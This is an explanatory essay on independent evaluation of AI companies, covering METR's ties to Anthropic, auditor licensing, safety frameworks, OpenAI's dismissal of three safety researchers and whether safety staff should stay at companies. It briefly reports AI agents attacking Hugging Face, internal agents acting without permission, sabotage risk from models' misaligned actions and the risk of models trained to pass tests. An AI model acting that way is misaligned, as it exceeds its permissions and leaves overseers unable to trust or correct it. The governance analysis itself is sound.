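METR takes no cash from AI companies for its work, but it accepts free use of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that this access is worth millions of dollars and that METR also lacks independence in other ways. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, and Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic.

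These ties would worry a financial auditor, but METR has published criticisms of Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, supported that conclusion. It reached similar conclusions in October and November. These conclusions could reflect an honest assessment of models that were still limited, but they could also reflect some reluctance to upset friends.

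Gyges's complaint about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Gyges also points out that METR has only about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands.

A bad finding therefore influences a company mainly by embarrassing it. After the May review, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, but nothing obliged the company to withdraw the model. Anthropic also writes its own thresholds, and it used the August report to announce a new one for automated research.

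Independent evaluators' findings can reach lawmakers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. A month later, METR's president testified about the incident to a Senate subcommittee (Painter, 2026). METR can also compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk of AI agents used inside the companies acting without permission.

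### Starting an evaluation organisation

METR began as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and later became independent. Researchers who want to found a similar organization can start by testing public models, which doesn't require anyone's permission. A good public track record probably makes it easier to get access to unreleased models and internal records.

Independent evaluators also need money that doesn't come from the companies they assess. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, now on the EU's scientific panel, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on how audits should be done. It had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would fund 14 people for two years. The target works out to about $460,000 per person per year, covering salaries and all other costs.

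Security takes a good part of an evaluator's budget. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its paid model access in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A group of four academics would struggle to protect a company's secrets from the same attackers.

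New organisations also compete with large firms. Anthropic's evaluators include the consultancy Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. A small organisation is more likely to succeed if it can test something that neither METR nor a consultancy tests well.

### Should evaluators need a licence?

A company can currently choose whoever it likes to evaluate its models. A licence could require evaluators to show that they are competent, secure and free of financial ties to the company. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers. The bill would have given certified companies some protection in lawsuits, but it didn't pass. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would not have required evaluators to be licensed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*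 (2026). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged the draft stronger than the main bill before Congress in some ways and weaker in others.

A licence does little good if the company still picks and pays its evaluator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Some factories hired their own auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

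That is good evidence for central funding and random assignment, but rechecking works there because a second inspector can measure the smoke again. As Cotra points out, the methods for evaluating AI models are missing, so two honest evaluators can read the same evidence about a model's aims and disagree, with no reliable way to settle it. She worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it, and she wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that outsiders can develop standards.

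A government could reasonably license evaluators now, based on their security and independence, and wait before prescribing tests. If it prescribed today's tests, companies might train their models to pass them.

### Who writes a company's safety rules

A company's safety framework links a model's dangerous abilities to precautions. For example, it might require certain safeguards before the company releases a model that could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. Machine-learning researchers do much of the work of defining "substantially help", designing a test for it and deciding how close a model can come to the limit before the company acts. They work with security specialists, lawyers and experts on particular threats.

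Others write risk reports, which explain why the company thinks its models are safe enough. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had four main authors. Two other employees wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an external one. The report found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, a co-author, used to run Open Philanthropy, an example of how small this field is. By August 2026, Anthropic's risk report also covered the review a model gets before staff can use it, and included a review by Claude.

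Release reviews give employees a more direct influence on products than any outside adviser has. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). People had to design those tests and report the bad results, but OpenAI's managers made the final decision and could have released the model anyway.

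Managers can also reorganise the teams that do the testing. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. This could bring safety work closer to the people who build the models, but it could also leave nobody whose main job is to object.

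Researchers in governance jobs at AI companies cannot sit on the EU's scientific panel, and their pay often includes shares. Those who own shares have a financial interest in the conclusion of any risk report they write about the company, however honest they are.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

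OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't say what the information was.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

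Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it ought to know. Either way, evaluators depend on staff to explain which records exist and what is missing from them, and those staff may now say less.

The law may give little protection to AI company employees who share information with outside evaluators. The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators. Anyone whose job includes talking to evaluators should get written rules on what they may share.

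### Whether to leave or stay

The day before OpenAI's announcement, Bengio (2026) published an open letter in Transformer that urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He grants that they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety work there isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He also warns of motivated reasoning, having spent years playing down the risks of his own research so he could keep doing it.

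Bengio has a stake in his advice. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI, and in the letter he asks readers to consider joining that kind of work. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. His argument may still be right, and this work gives people who leave somewhere to go.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's warning when he resigned in September. Benton, who had left the company's safety team two weeks earlier, says his former colleagues may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but that less careful people may replace them if they stop.

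The strength of the replacement argument depends on the job. Someone who makes models more capable is probably easy to replace at a company that thousands of people want to join, so leaving does little to slow the company, but staying does nothing for safety either. Someone who designs the tests that stop a release is harder to replace, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that such work can matter. People with large salaries and unsold shares also have a financial reason to accept the argument. Coxon told Time that many colleagues had resigned themselves to the race.

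Bengio's case is more convincing as a criticism of the industry than as advice to everyone in it. If all the safety staff left at once, the companies might slow down out of embarrassment or because they couldn't meet their own rules, or they might carry on with weaker tests. Nobody has good evidence on which is more likely, and one person's departure is unlikely to cause either.

Benton went to METR, where he can use what he learned at Anthropic to examine AI companies from outside. Few others can make the same move, because METR has only about 35 people. Its team at Anthropic will also need employees willing to answer its questions, so some people who want outside checks to succeed may be more useful if they stay at Anthropic.
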